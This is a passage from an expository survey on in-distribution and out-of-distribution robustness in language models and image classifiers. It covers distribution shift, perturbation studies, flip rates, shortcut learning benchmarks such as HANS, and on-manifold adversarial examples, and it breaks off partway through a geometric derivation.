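# In-distribution and out-of-distribution robustness in language models

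## Training distributions, edits and distribution shift

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text; chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on one. Robustness is the degree to which a model's answers stay correct when its input changes. In *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) use the term for changes ranging from typing errors and rephrased questions to deliberate attacks and unfamiliar subject matter, and note that the field has no standard definition of it.

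Robustness failures in language models arise in at least two ways. Sometimes the input resembles nothing in the training data, such as a question in a language that the data barely contained. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution. In other cases, the model answers one ordinary question correctly and gets another wrong, though the two differ only by a typo, a synonym or a different number. Researchers disagree about what this second kind of failure shows, and much of the disagreement is about what "the distribution" is and how to tell whether a question lies inside it.

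### How a language model learns from text

A tokeniser splits text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model works on these tokens and has no direct access to the letters. Most strings can be validly split in several ways. The split the tokeniser produces is called the canonical tokenisation, and any other valid split is non-canonical.

During pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next in a text. For a text $x$ of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

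$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. A next token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss; one to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training changes $\theta$ in small steps so as to lower the sum, and over trillions of tokens this pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. Common patterns drive many of those steps and rare ones very few.

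Most developers keep their data private, but a few publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. A "midtraining" stage followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents. Post-training, which turns such a base model into an assistant, came last. It usually has three steps, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and good responses. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of responses, one preferable to the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a fixed rule checks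 them. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same sequence for a newer open model, so it is still in use.

### Three distributions

The training distribution is the process that produced a model's training text, described by the probability $p(x)$ of each possible text $x$. The training data are one large sample from that process. The process includes the engineers' choices as well as the habits of people who write on the web. For example, Ettinger and colleagues show a sampling schedule for web text that discards the lowest-quality 40 percent and repeats the top 5 percent seven times. Their final mix also gives science and software far more weight than they have on the web.

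A language model has several training distributions because each training stage uses its own data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test generalisation, defines separate distributions for pretraining, later training and testing, and classifies each shift by which of these distributions it falls between. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for searching a model's complete training data, reports that an earlier model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, had about 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining data and 1.6 billion of post-training data. A form of text that makes up most of the post-training data can therefore be very rare in the training data as a whole.

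The benchmark distribution is the process by which people wrote and selected the test questions. GSM8K, a widely used collection of school-level arithmetic word problems, shows how it can overlap with the other distributions. *OLMo-Detect* describes reinforcement-learning data for OLMo models that include the GSM8K training set. Roughly 19 percent of Olmo 3's midtraining mix is synthetic mathematics, and Ettinger and colleagues report that the largest source of it was generated to raise GSM8K scores. A trial run on 10 billion tokens, half of them from this source, raised the GSM8K score by 38.2 points. The team also removed midtraining text that matched any benchmark in its test suite. This guards against contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, but it leaves word problems in GSM8K's form, a short story with numbers and a question at the end, as common as before.

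An edit can thus fall inside one distribution and outside another. A misspelt word problem is plausible on a homework forum, and so in pretraining data, but unlikely in a benchmark whose editors corrected the spelling. Whether it occurs in post-training depends on whether the prompts came from real users or from another model. Open models let researchers study these stages separately. For instance, *Represented but misread* (2026) compares checkpoints taken after each post-training step of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, three model families with published training data.

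### Support and density

A perturbation, or edit, is a small, deliberate change to an input. An edit is in-distribution if the resulting text still has non-negligible probability under the training distribution. "Non-negligible" can mean two different things here.

"In-distribution" can be defined by support or by density. The support of a distribution is the set of everything that can occur, $\{x : p(x) > 0\}$, so under this definition a text is either in-distribution or not. This is nearly useless for text from the open web, where someone might type almost anything, so almost every string has positive probability. Density is how often a text occurs. Under this definition, being in-distribution is a matter of degree, and any boundary is a threshold that someone has to choose.

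Measuring density also requires deciding what to count. Take the problem "Maya has 3 boxes with 12 pencils in each. She gives away 7 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?" With 1,000 possible names, 500 possible objects and three numbers from 1 to 99, this one template yields about 485 billion different questions. The training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct contain 3.2 billion documents. Even if every document were a different version of Maya's problem, more than 99 percent of the versions would be missing. The probability of an exact string is therefore of little use, and we need the probability of a form instead, such as a two-step word problem about small numbers, or such a problem with two letters swapped. But there is no single right level of detail for describing a form, and any question becomes rare if its form is described narrowly enough.

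Once the form is defined, its expected count is easy to calculate. A form that turns up in one document in a million should occur about 3,200 times among 3.2 billion documents. At one in a billion it should occur about three times, and at one in a trillion almost certainly never. Exposure is the number of times the form actually occurred in the sample. Density is a property of the process that produced the sample, so a rare form can by chance occur more or less often than its density predicts.

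*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly out-of-distribution data are hard to define for models with very large training sets, and constructs a small case where the boundary is clear. The experiment uses TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos. Typos are common in web text, but a model trained from scratch on these stories, with one character per token, has essentially no exposure to them, so every typo is outside its distribution.

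### Covariate shift and concept shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training data and the process that produces the model's inputs in use. The term applies to a stream of questions, although a single question can be out-of-distribution.

The joint probability of inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$ factors as $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, and either factor can change. In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$, the rule that links an input to its correct output, stays the same. An example is replacing schoolchildren's questions with nurses' questions that use the same arithmetic. In concept shift, the correct output for the same input changes. The 2022 review gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) mentions a negative word that becomes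 slang for something good. If Maya's problem said "a dozen" instead of "12", the answer would be 29 where a dozen means twelve, but 32 in a bakery where it means thirteen. The 2022 review calls a change in both factors full shift.

Terminology varies between papers. The review calls concept shift "label shift", a term other writers reserve for a change in how often each label occurs. Štefánik (2022), in *Methods for Estimating and Improving Robustness of Language Models*, uses "distribution" and "domain" interchangeably, and the review notes that nobody has a precise definition of a domain. The review also uses the category "assumed shift" for studies that assume training and test data differ without checking, often because the training data are secret. Much of the research on commercial models falls into this category.

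A more consequential disagreement is whether edited text is out-of-distribution. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023), Li, Liu and colleagues classed all adversarially perturbed text as out-of-distribution, arguing that perturbing texts creates a new distribution around the original one. This is partly right, because a test set in which every question has a typo differs from a web in which a few do. That difference is a covariate shift even if each question is the sort of thing people type. But whether a given question lies outside the training distribution depends on its own density under that distribution, which can't be determined just from the fact that it was perturbed.

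### Average case and worst case

Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer, and let the loss $\ell$ be 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. Write $P$ for the questions in the training distribution, paired with their correct answers. The expected error on that distribution is

$$R_P = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

Under distribution shift the formula is the same, with a different process $Q$ supplying the questions:

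$$R_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

For edits, the questions still come from $P$, but something happens to them on the way. Let $e$ be an edit and $y_e$ the correct answer after it. If $e$ is drawn at random from a set $A$ of allowed edits, the expected error is

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim A}\left[\ell(f(e(x)), y_e)\right]$$

and if someone picks the most damaging allowed edit for each question, it is

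$$R_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{e\in A}\,\ell(f(e(x)), y_e)\right]$$

Average-case robustness is accuracy when changes are drawn at random, $1 - R_{\text{avg}}$, and worst-case robustness is accuracy when an adversary chooses them, $1 - R_{\text{worst}}$. The distinction comes from image recognition, where *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) contrasted random corruptions, such as a camera might produce, with changes tailored to fool one classifier. Worst-case robustness depends on where the formula takes the maximum. Read literally, the 2019 paper's formula picks one change for the whole test set. The formula in *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (2023), credited to Madry and colleagues, picks a separate change for each input, as above.

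The gap between these measures can be wide. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, and each of ten allowed edits breaks a different two of them. A random edit produces 2 percent errors, as does the single worst edit applied to every question, but choosing the worst edit for each question produces 20 percent. The random-edit figure is relevant to someone who makes the occasional typo, while the per-question figure is more useful if users are expected to rephrase until they get the answer they want. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) estimates something close to the per-question worst case, using a strict accuracy that counts a question as correct only if the model answers every paraphrase correctly. A short list of paraphrases can only understate the worst case, since it may not include the most damaging wording.

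### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

A meaning-preserving edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, so $y_e = y$ and a robust model should give the same answer as before. When an edit changes the correct answer, as a new number usually does, a model that answered the original correctly should also answer the edited version correctly, just as someone who can work out 3 × 12 − 7 can also work out 3 × 14 − 7. Brittleness is the tendency of a model's correctness to change under edits of either kind that should not affect it.

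Studies need to check whether their edits preserve meaning. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a library of 68 perturbations intended to change the tokens a model receives without changing the meaning. Tran had a second language model judge 313 pairs of original and edited text. Changes to layout, to conventions such as quotation marks, and to surrounding spaces scored 1.00, because the judge found the meaning unchanged every time. Word-level noise such as typos and synonyms scored 0.74. The mean across all the perturbations that Tran counts as natural and harmless was 0.67, against 0.15 for a control group of edits that changed the content. Some of the shortfall reflects the judge, which, for instance, treated an added expression of urgency as a different message. Even so, a study that counts every changed answer after a "harmless" edit as a model error will sometimes include correct responses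 to a changed meaning.

### One word problem, five changes

The original question is "Maya has 3 boxes with 12 pencils in each. She gives away 7 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?" The answer is 29.

| Change | The question afterwards | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A new number | 14 pencils in each box in place of 12 | 35 |
| A typo | "How many pencisl does she have left?" | 29 |
| A rare paraphrase | "Of pencils boxed by the dozen, three boxes in all, Maya parts with seven. What number remains to her?" | 29 |
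| A non-canonical tokenisation | The same characters, but with "pencils" split into pieces that the tokeniser would not have chosen | 29 |
| An unfamiliar domain | "A lace pattern has 3 motifs, each worked with 12 pairs of bobbins. The maker throws out 7 pairs. How many pairs are still in work?" | 29 |

Whether the new number is in-distribution depends on how common problems of this form are in the training data with numbers of this size. The number 14 is surely common in such problems, but 48,317 might not be.

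For the typo, we need to count both the misspelling and misspelt word problems in each training stage. Where the data are public, a search engine such as infini-gram can count the misspelling in a fraction of a second, but *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) warns that exact-match counts are lower bounds. They miss sentences reprinted with a curly quotation mark or a different line break, because these changes produce a different token sequence. They also miss text from any training stage that the index leaves out.

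String search is even less useful for the paraphrase, because almost any new sentence of that length will return zero matches, whether its style is common or strange. Judging whether the paraphrase is rare requires estimating how common its style is in the training data, and that estimate depends on how similarity is measured.

Whether the altered tokenisation is in-distribution depends on the training software. If the pipeline always used the canonical split, the altered token sequence had probability zero in training, however ordinary the sentence. Of the five changes, this is the only one that the support reading can clearly classify as out-of-distribution.

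For the lace problem, it matters how much of the training data is about lace and how much of that writing contains arithmetic. The model also has to interpret "throws out" as "removes from the work", or the covariate shift becomes a concept shift. A single lace question is only an unusual input, but there is distribution shift if a lace school adopts the model and such questions arrive all day.

When a model's training data is secret, nobody outside the company can establish most of these facts, so researchers use proxies or judge what is plausible.

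### Flips

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, someone edits each one without changing its meaning, and the model answers the edited versions. It gets 90 right both times.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Accuracy did not change, but 16 answers flipped, meaning they went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the 16 had been 14 losses and 2 gains, accuracy would have fallen to 78 with the same number of flips, so neither figure determines the other. Tran reports a real case in which swapping in easily confused words left accuracy on a set of school science questions almost unchanged for every model tested, while around fifty answers per model changed. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*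 (2026) found two small models that changed about 19.5 percent of their answers under the same kind of edit; one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8. The 19.5 percent includes switches from one wrong answer to another, as many published flip rates do. In the table above, such switches would be counted among the 2 answers that stayed wrong.

Some flips would happen even without the edit, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on a second try. Suppose the model above always gets 80 of the questions right and has an even chance of getting each of the other 20 right. Its average score is 90, and two runs on identical, unedited questions will differ on 10 of them on average. Perhaps only six of the 16 flips, then, are due to the edit.

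Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, correct for this by asking each unaltered question 20 times and subtracting the change expected from chance alone. They placed meaningless text in front of the questions rather than editing them, but the same statistics apply. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose by 0.6 points, while the probability of a correct answer on a single question changed by 4.9 points on average after the correction.

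Edits also tend to flip a model's answer when its preferred answer only narrowly led the runner-up. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of edited French text, sorted correctly answered questions by the size of this lead. For three Qwen3 models, between 83 and 96 percent of the flips from right to wrong came from the quarter of questions with the smallest lead. This result does not explain why those leads were small.

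### Four views and four questions

Four views compete over what such failures show:

- Errors inside the training distribution are the more serious ones, because nobody can excuse them by pointing to unfamiliar input.
- They are ordinary generalisation errors: a model that learned from a finite sample will be wrong somewhere, and an edit merely moves the question to one of those places.
- Rarity in the training data explains them, since an edited form may be possible and still have occurred too seldom for the model to learn it well.
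- Models also handle forms that they have never seen, such as non-canonical tokenisations, so low exposure cannot be the whole explanation.

These views can all be partly true, but they differ on four questions. The first is whether edited questions stay inside the training distribution. If they usually don't, the view that in-distribution errors are more serious loses many of its examples. The second is whether adding a perturbed form to the training data makes a model robust to it, which must be mostly true for the rarity view to hold. The third is whether common edits still change the answers of strong models. If these are ordinary errors, they should become less frequent as models improve. The fourth is whether robustness to edits predicts robustness to distribution shift. If the same weakness causes both kinds of failure, a model that withstands typos would probably be a good choice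 for the lace school too, but if the causes are separate, each kind of robustness would need its own test.

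## The view that errors inside the training distribution are the more serious ones

When a model fails on an unfamiliar kind of input, its developers can explain the failure and usually fix it by collecting more data of that kind. They have no such explanation or remedy when it fails on a kind of input that the training data covered well. People who consider these errors more serious add that they can occur in ordinary use, without an attacker. An adversarial example, in the usual sense, is an input that someone has altered to cause an error, often by adding noise that no camera or typist would produce.

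A good test score doesn't rule out errors inside the training distribution. Researchers usually measure accuracy on held-out data, which come from the same process as the training data but aren't used in training. Suppose each question has 200 slightly different versions, and a model answers 99.9 percent of all versions correctly, with its errors scattered at random. About 18 percent of the questions then have at least one version that the model gets wrong. With 5,000 versions per question, the share is over 99 percent, although the average error rate is still 0.1 percent. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower the share, but the held-out score doesn't show where they are.

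### Rendered scenes with a known distribution

It is hard to show that an error lies inside the training distribution. The clearest demonstration comes from image recognition, where researchers can generate the images and so know the distribution exactly. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) generated their images with a graphics program. The final journal version is *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025). Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Strike With a Pose*, had earlier searched rendered scenes for images that a classifier got wrong, but they studied familiar objects in strange poses, which they described as out-of-distribution. Madan's team wanted to know whether errors would remain when the images came from within the training distribution.

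Each of their scenes contains one object, one camera and between one and four lights. Ten numbers describe the camera: its position, the point it looks at, which way up it is and its field of view. Eleven more describe the size, position, direction and colour of each light. The program draws these numbers at random from uniform distributions with fixed limits. About 40 three-dimensional models in each of 11 categories, with 1,000 images of each model, gave roughly half a million training images. Every object had the same plain material and every scene the same background, so a classifier could not use texture or setting to identify the category. The sampling also favoured no viewing direction, so rare angles cannot explain the errors.

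The team then looked for errors with a procedure they call CMA-Search. It starts from an image that the classifier gets right, renders new images with slightly different camera settings, and records the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct category for each one. It centres the next batch around the settings that came closest to causing an error, and continues until the classifier makes a mistake or 15 rounds have passed. The search adds no noise to the images and stays within the limits used in training, so any error it finds is on an image that could have appeared in the training data.

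For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, the search found an error near 71 percent of correctly classified images by moving the camera, with an average change of 1.83 percent of the available range. Changing the lighting instead produced an error in 42 percent of cases, with an average change of 6.52 percent. The 2025 version reports the same success rates, "over 71%" and 42 percent. The early version also has results for other classifiers:

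| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out images | Errors found by moving the camera | Average camera change | Errors found by changing the light | Average light change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-Aliased Network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly Shift Invariant Network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
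| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeIT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeIT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

The last three are transformers, the type of network language models also use. The two networks in the middle have designs that reduce sensitivity to shifts of the object within the frame. They did better than the others on held-out images, but small changes of perspective still made them fail about half the time.

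None of these classifiers was very accurate. If ResNet18 gets a quarter of random images wrong, then five random images will include at least one error about 76 percent of the time, so a success rate of 71 percent is unremarkable on its own. But the errors are strikingly close to the starting image. The more accurate networks were also generally harder to fool by moving the camera, as we would expect if these were ordinary errors.

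The 71 percent is also a worst-case figure, and the study does not report how often a random nudge of the camera would cause an error. Madan and colleagues are right that the errors exist without an attacker creating them, but their success rates come from a search that works much like an attack, except for the limits on where it may look. Because rendering is slow, each measurement used only 20 starting images, repeated ten times, so the rates are not very precise.

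Madan and colleagues checked one alternative explanation, that the classifiers' errors cluster in particularly difficult regions of the distribution. People find objects harder to recognise upside down or from unusual angles, so the classifiers might have failed more often on those views. The researchers plotted the misclassified images by camera position, viewing target, orientation and field of view, and found no clear pattern.

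The evidence from photographs is weaker. The team took images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used a separate model to generate views from slightly shifted camera positions. The search again found misclassifications by both ResNet18 and OpenAI's CLIP, but the team concedes in the early version that nobody can be sure the generated views are in-distribution. The 2025 version extends the findings to a second collection, Co3D.

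### Near-perfect accuracy with errors nearby

A simpler experiment in the early version avoids the problem of inaccurate classifiers. Each data point is a list of numbers. In one class every number lies between −10 and 10, and in the other between 20 and 40. A rule that tests whether a single number exceeds 15 would classify every point correctly.

Madan and colleagues trained small neural networks on such points and attacked the networks that scored above 99 percent on held-out data. Until the training set became very large, the search could start from essentially every correctly classified point and find a misclassified one that was still inside the correct class's range. They attribute this to the geometry of high-dimensional data, in which most points lie close to a boundary between classes. The search could run for 1,500 rounds, so a "nearby" error could be further from its starting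 point here than in the image experiments. As the training set grew, the errors moved further from the starting points, and the success rate dropped only once they fell outside the distribution.

The amount of data needed to reach that stage grew quickly with the number of dimensions (the length of each list). Going from 20 dimensions to 100 required almost 100 times as much data, and at 500 dimensions, 10 million training points were not enough. If richer data behaves similarly, developers can't expect to remove in-distribution errors just by collecting somewhat more of the same kind of data.

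The team also tried the standard defence of adding the discovered errors to the training set. They added 20,000 of them to 100,000 ordinary points in 100 dimensions and retrained, but the search still succeeded from every starting point. They explain that errors from inside the distribution are simply more training data, and 20,000 points are a small addition. This fits their other result, that robust networks did appear at 100,000 points in 20 dimensions, since 100 dimensions require almost 100 times as much data as 20. The experiment therefore shows that adding a modest number of discovered errors didn't help in this case, but it doesn't show that retraining can't work. The team also didn't report trying this defence on the rendered images. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) applies a similar defence to images, fine-tuning classifiers on a mixture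 of natural images and images from viewpoints chosen to fool them, to make them less sensitive to viewpoint.

Even with plenty of data, some networks turned out robust and others did not. To find out why, the team took one robust network, trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions, and varied one random element at a time. Repeating the search on the same network gave an average success rate of 14 percent. Retraining with a different random order of training steps gave 22 percent, and retraining on a fresh sample of data gave 8 percent. But changing the initialisation, the random values of the network's weights before training, raised the rate to 99 percent.

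This result strengthens the point about test scores. Two networks with the same design and training data can both classify held-out points almost perfectly, while one withstands the search and the other nearly always fails. I don't think this proves that good initialisations are the key to robustness in general, because the team started from a network they had selected for being robust, and a new random start may just have returned them to the usual case.

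### Shortcuts that a test set shares with its training data

Researchers can't render sentences from camera settings as they can images, so the argument for language models rests on how datasets are built. Researchers typically collect examples, shuffle them and set some aside as the test set, so any accidental pattern in how people wrote the examples will appear in both the training and test sets. A shortcut is a rule that uses such a pattern to get the right answers without performing the intended task, and shortcut learning is the tendency of training to produce models that rely on shortcuts. A model that uses a shortcut can score as well on the test set as one that has the intended skill. Small edits to the examples that break the pattern can show which of the two a model has learned.

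Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, point out that in SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment examples, in either the training or the test set. These words have nothing to do with entailment, but a model can score higher by avoiding that answer whenever it sees them. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) describes a more extreme case, in which a model that saw only the hypotheses scored 69 percent on SNLI's test set, even though it's usually impossible to tell whether a premise entails a hypothesis without reading the premise.

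McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed a test called HANS to catch a particular family of shortcuts. Consider this pair:

- Premise: "The judge was paid by the actor." Hypothesis: "The actor paid the judge."
- Premise: "The actor was paid by the judge." Hypothesis: "The actor paid the judge."

The hypothesis follows from the premise in the first case but not in the second. A model that predicts "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is built from the premise's words will give that answer both times. It gets the first case right for a bad reason, which swapping two nouns reveals.

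McCoy and colleagues had reason to expect this behaviour. In MNLI, their training dataset, they counted 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them by learning a second shortcut, based on negation. HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, half of them consistent with the shortcuts. To avoid penalising models for unfamiliar verbs, the team used only verbs that occurred in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MNLI's training set.

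All four models scored well on the MNLI test set. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10 percent in most cases, while guessing would have given 50 percent. BERT, the strongest of the four, got none of the pairs right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. It scored 39 percent on pairs where the premise says that two people saw a third and the hypothesis says that one of the two saw the other.

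Gardner and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure. They asked experts to make small changes to examples from existing test sets, usually so that the correct answer changed, and called the result a contrast set. For instance, if a caption says that two dogs of similar colour face each other, changing "two" to "three" makes it false but leaves almost everything else intact. The experts did not consult a model's answers, so that the edits would not target one model's peculiarities. Across ten datasets, covering tasks from grammar to reading comprehension, models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25 percent. The drop was especially clear when a model had to answer every example in a contrast set correctly. A bad result shows that a model has not learned the task, but Gardner's team warns that a good result does not prove that it has, since experts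 will never write down every relevant variation.

Similar edits can be made to training data as well as test data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, people revised either the premise or the hypothesis of a pair so that it needed a different label. A model trained on 500,000 original pairs scored 90.4 percent on original test pairs and 64.3 percent on revised ones. Another model, trained on only 8,300 original and revised pairs, scored 67.1 percent on the revised test. On the original test it scored 73.5 percent, compared with 77.8 percent for a model trained on 8,300 original pairs. Part of that drop may come from losing useful shortcuts, since the hypothesis-only model fell from 69 to 44 percent when its training data included the revised pairs.

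Howard, Singer and colleagues argued in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, so they had a language model generate looser rewrites with more varied wording. Adding these to the training data improved the classification of reviews as positive or negative, both on familiar data and on data from other sources. In some settings the rewrites worked better than examples that people had edited by hand. Stopping a model from relying on a shortcut may therefore not require minimal edits, although they make it easier to see which feature the model was using.

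Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *A Geometrical Approach to Finding Difficult Examples in Language*, found that replacing Kirsten Dunst's name with another actor's in one film review turned a classifier's verdict from positive to negative. In another review, they replaced "worst" with "best", "poorly" with "brilliantly" and several more words with their opposites, and the verdict stayed negative. Accuracy fell to as little as 20 percent on examples that the team had selected as fragile.

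### How far the evidence carries over to language models

The language results support this view less directly than the rendered images do, because many of the edited examples may have been outside the training distribution. McCoy and colleagues chose their pairs because MNLI contained so few like them. Adding such pairs to the training data made the failures less severe, as one would expect if rarity were the cause. Gardner and colleagues describe contrast sets as filling gaps that the writers of a dataset left by accident. An example in such a gap belongs to the task that the dataset was meant to represent, but the process that produced the dataset would seldom generate it. By the standard that Madan's team applied to camera positions, many of these examples would not count as in-distribution.

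The older models also learned each task from a single labelled dataset, whereas current language models are trained on trillions of tokens of general text, which surely includes every combination of who pays whom. The edited sentences are therefore more plausibly in-distribution for current models, but the old accuracy figures don't apply to those models.

There is also a reasonable case that out-of-distribution errors are more serious. A random held-out test already shows roughly how often in-distribution errors will occur in ordinary use. ResNet18's 25 percent error rate, for example, was known before anyone searched for errors. When inputs come from a new distribution, the old test gives no such estimate, and the error rate could be anything. In-distribution errors are the greater worry when someone can keep trying variations until one causes an error, or when people treat a high score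 as proof that a model has mastered a task.

This view is hard to apply to commercial language models, mainly because nobody outside the developer can do what Madan's team did. Their experiment needed an explicit description of the training distribution and a way to draw new examples from any part of it. Madan and colleagues note that image collections scraped from the internet provide neither, and the same is true of scraped text. Outsiders can search the training data of an open model such as Olmo 3, but they can't draw new questions close to a given one from the distribution that produced that data. A researcher could train a small model on text generated from known rules and search for its errors in a similar way, but this would show only that the small model has such errors.

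## The view that these are ordinary generalisation errors

Generalisation error is another name for $R_P$, a model's expected error on fresh inputs from its training distribution. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) used the idea of a data manifold to argue that the in-distribution failures of image classifiers are simply generalisation errors.

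A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly curved and with many dimensions, inside a larger space. An image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, but almost all points in that space look like static. If we take one printed "A" and vary only its position, slant, size and rotation, six numbers describe every image we can make, so the images form a six-dimensional surface inside the 784-dimensional space. The data manifold is the surface on which the data lie. An ordinary adversarial attack may change any pixel, and the resulting image usually lies off this surface. An on-manifold attack changes only the six numbers, so it produces images that the data could have contained.

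Stutz and colleagues also require that the change leave the correct answer alone. For an image with label $y$, an altered version $\tilde{x}$ is an on-manifold adversarial example if the classifier's answer is not $y$ although $y$ is still the most probable label under the data distribution:

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \text{ for all } y' \neq y$$

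An adversarial image that lies on the data manifold has non-zero probability under the data distribution, so images like it would appear as test errors in a large enough test set. On this view, robustness on the manifold is the same as generalisation.

### Attacks that stay on the manifold

The team tested this on FONTS, which they generated from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with random shifts, slants, sizes and rotations. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each one by searching over the transformations. As the training set grew, test error and the attack's success rate fell together. The same happened on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where the team had to approximate the manifold with a generative model.

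By contrast, the success rate of attacks on the pixels hardly changed with test error, except for classifiers trained on adversarial examples. The point on the FONTS manifold nearest to each attacked image was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image in a direction almost perpendicular to the manifold.

The relation was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to their generative model, whose images were not close enough to the classifiers' real errors. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, attack success still fell with test error, but most of the attacked images did not look realistic. None of these plots can establish that test error determines nearby errors or the reverse, because the team varied the amount of training data, and more data could reduce both.

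Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, ran a larger test in which they knew the manifold exactly. Their classifier judged whether a curve crosses itself. They generated each curve from a formula and computed its label with a program, so they could train on 66 million images without repeating any. The classifier scored 98.75 percent on held-out images. Accuracy fell to 94.8 percent under the most effective on-manifold attack, and to 12.86 percent under an attack that made hard-to-see changes to the pixels. The on-manifold attack therefore found a nearby error for only about 4 images in 100, compared with the 71 percent that Madan and colleagues found for a much less accurate classifier on a different task.

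The errors were also understandable, because they tended to be near the true boundary between classes. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each curve was from one with a different correct label. Of the images that the classifier got wrong without any attack, 53 percent were within the smallest distance they measured, compared with 6 percent of images in general. Errors found by the on-manifold attack also tended to be nearer the boundary than a typical image, though not as near as the ordinary errors. Many were curves that a person would have to look at twice. A few were relatively far from the boundary, so nearness to it does not explain them.

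### Why rare errors can lie close to most points

Let $E$ be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Its test error is $\mu(E)$, the probability that a random input falls in $E$. Its robustness depends on $d(E)$, the average distance from a random input to the nearest point of $E$. The on-manifold experiments show only that these two quantities often change together. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found a case in which $\mu(E)$ sets a limit on $d(E)$, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (titled *Adversarial Spheres* in its workshop version).

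The data lie on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Each sphere is a manifold whose shape we know exactly. The derivation concerns the inner sphere.

A point on the inner sphere satisfies $x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2 = 1$. By symmetry, each coordinate contributes $1/n$ to this sum on average, so a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. For large $n$, each coordinate is approximately normal, with mean 0 and variance $1/n$. Most of the sphere therefore lies near its equator, where $x_1 = 0$, whichever direction we choose for $x_1$.

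Now suppose that a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of the sphere wrong, and that we may put these errors anywhere. To keep them as far as possible from the average point, we should gather them into a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut:

$$E = \{x : x_1 > \alpha/\sqrt{n}\}$$

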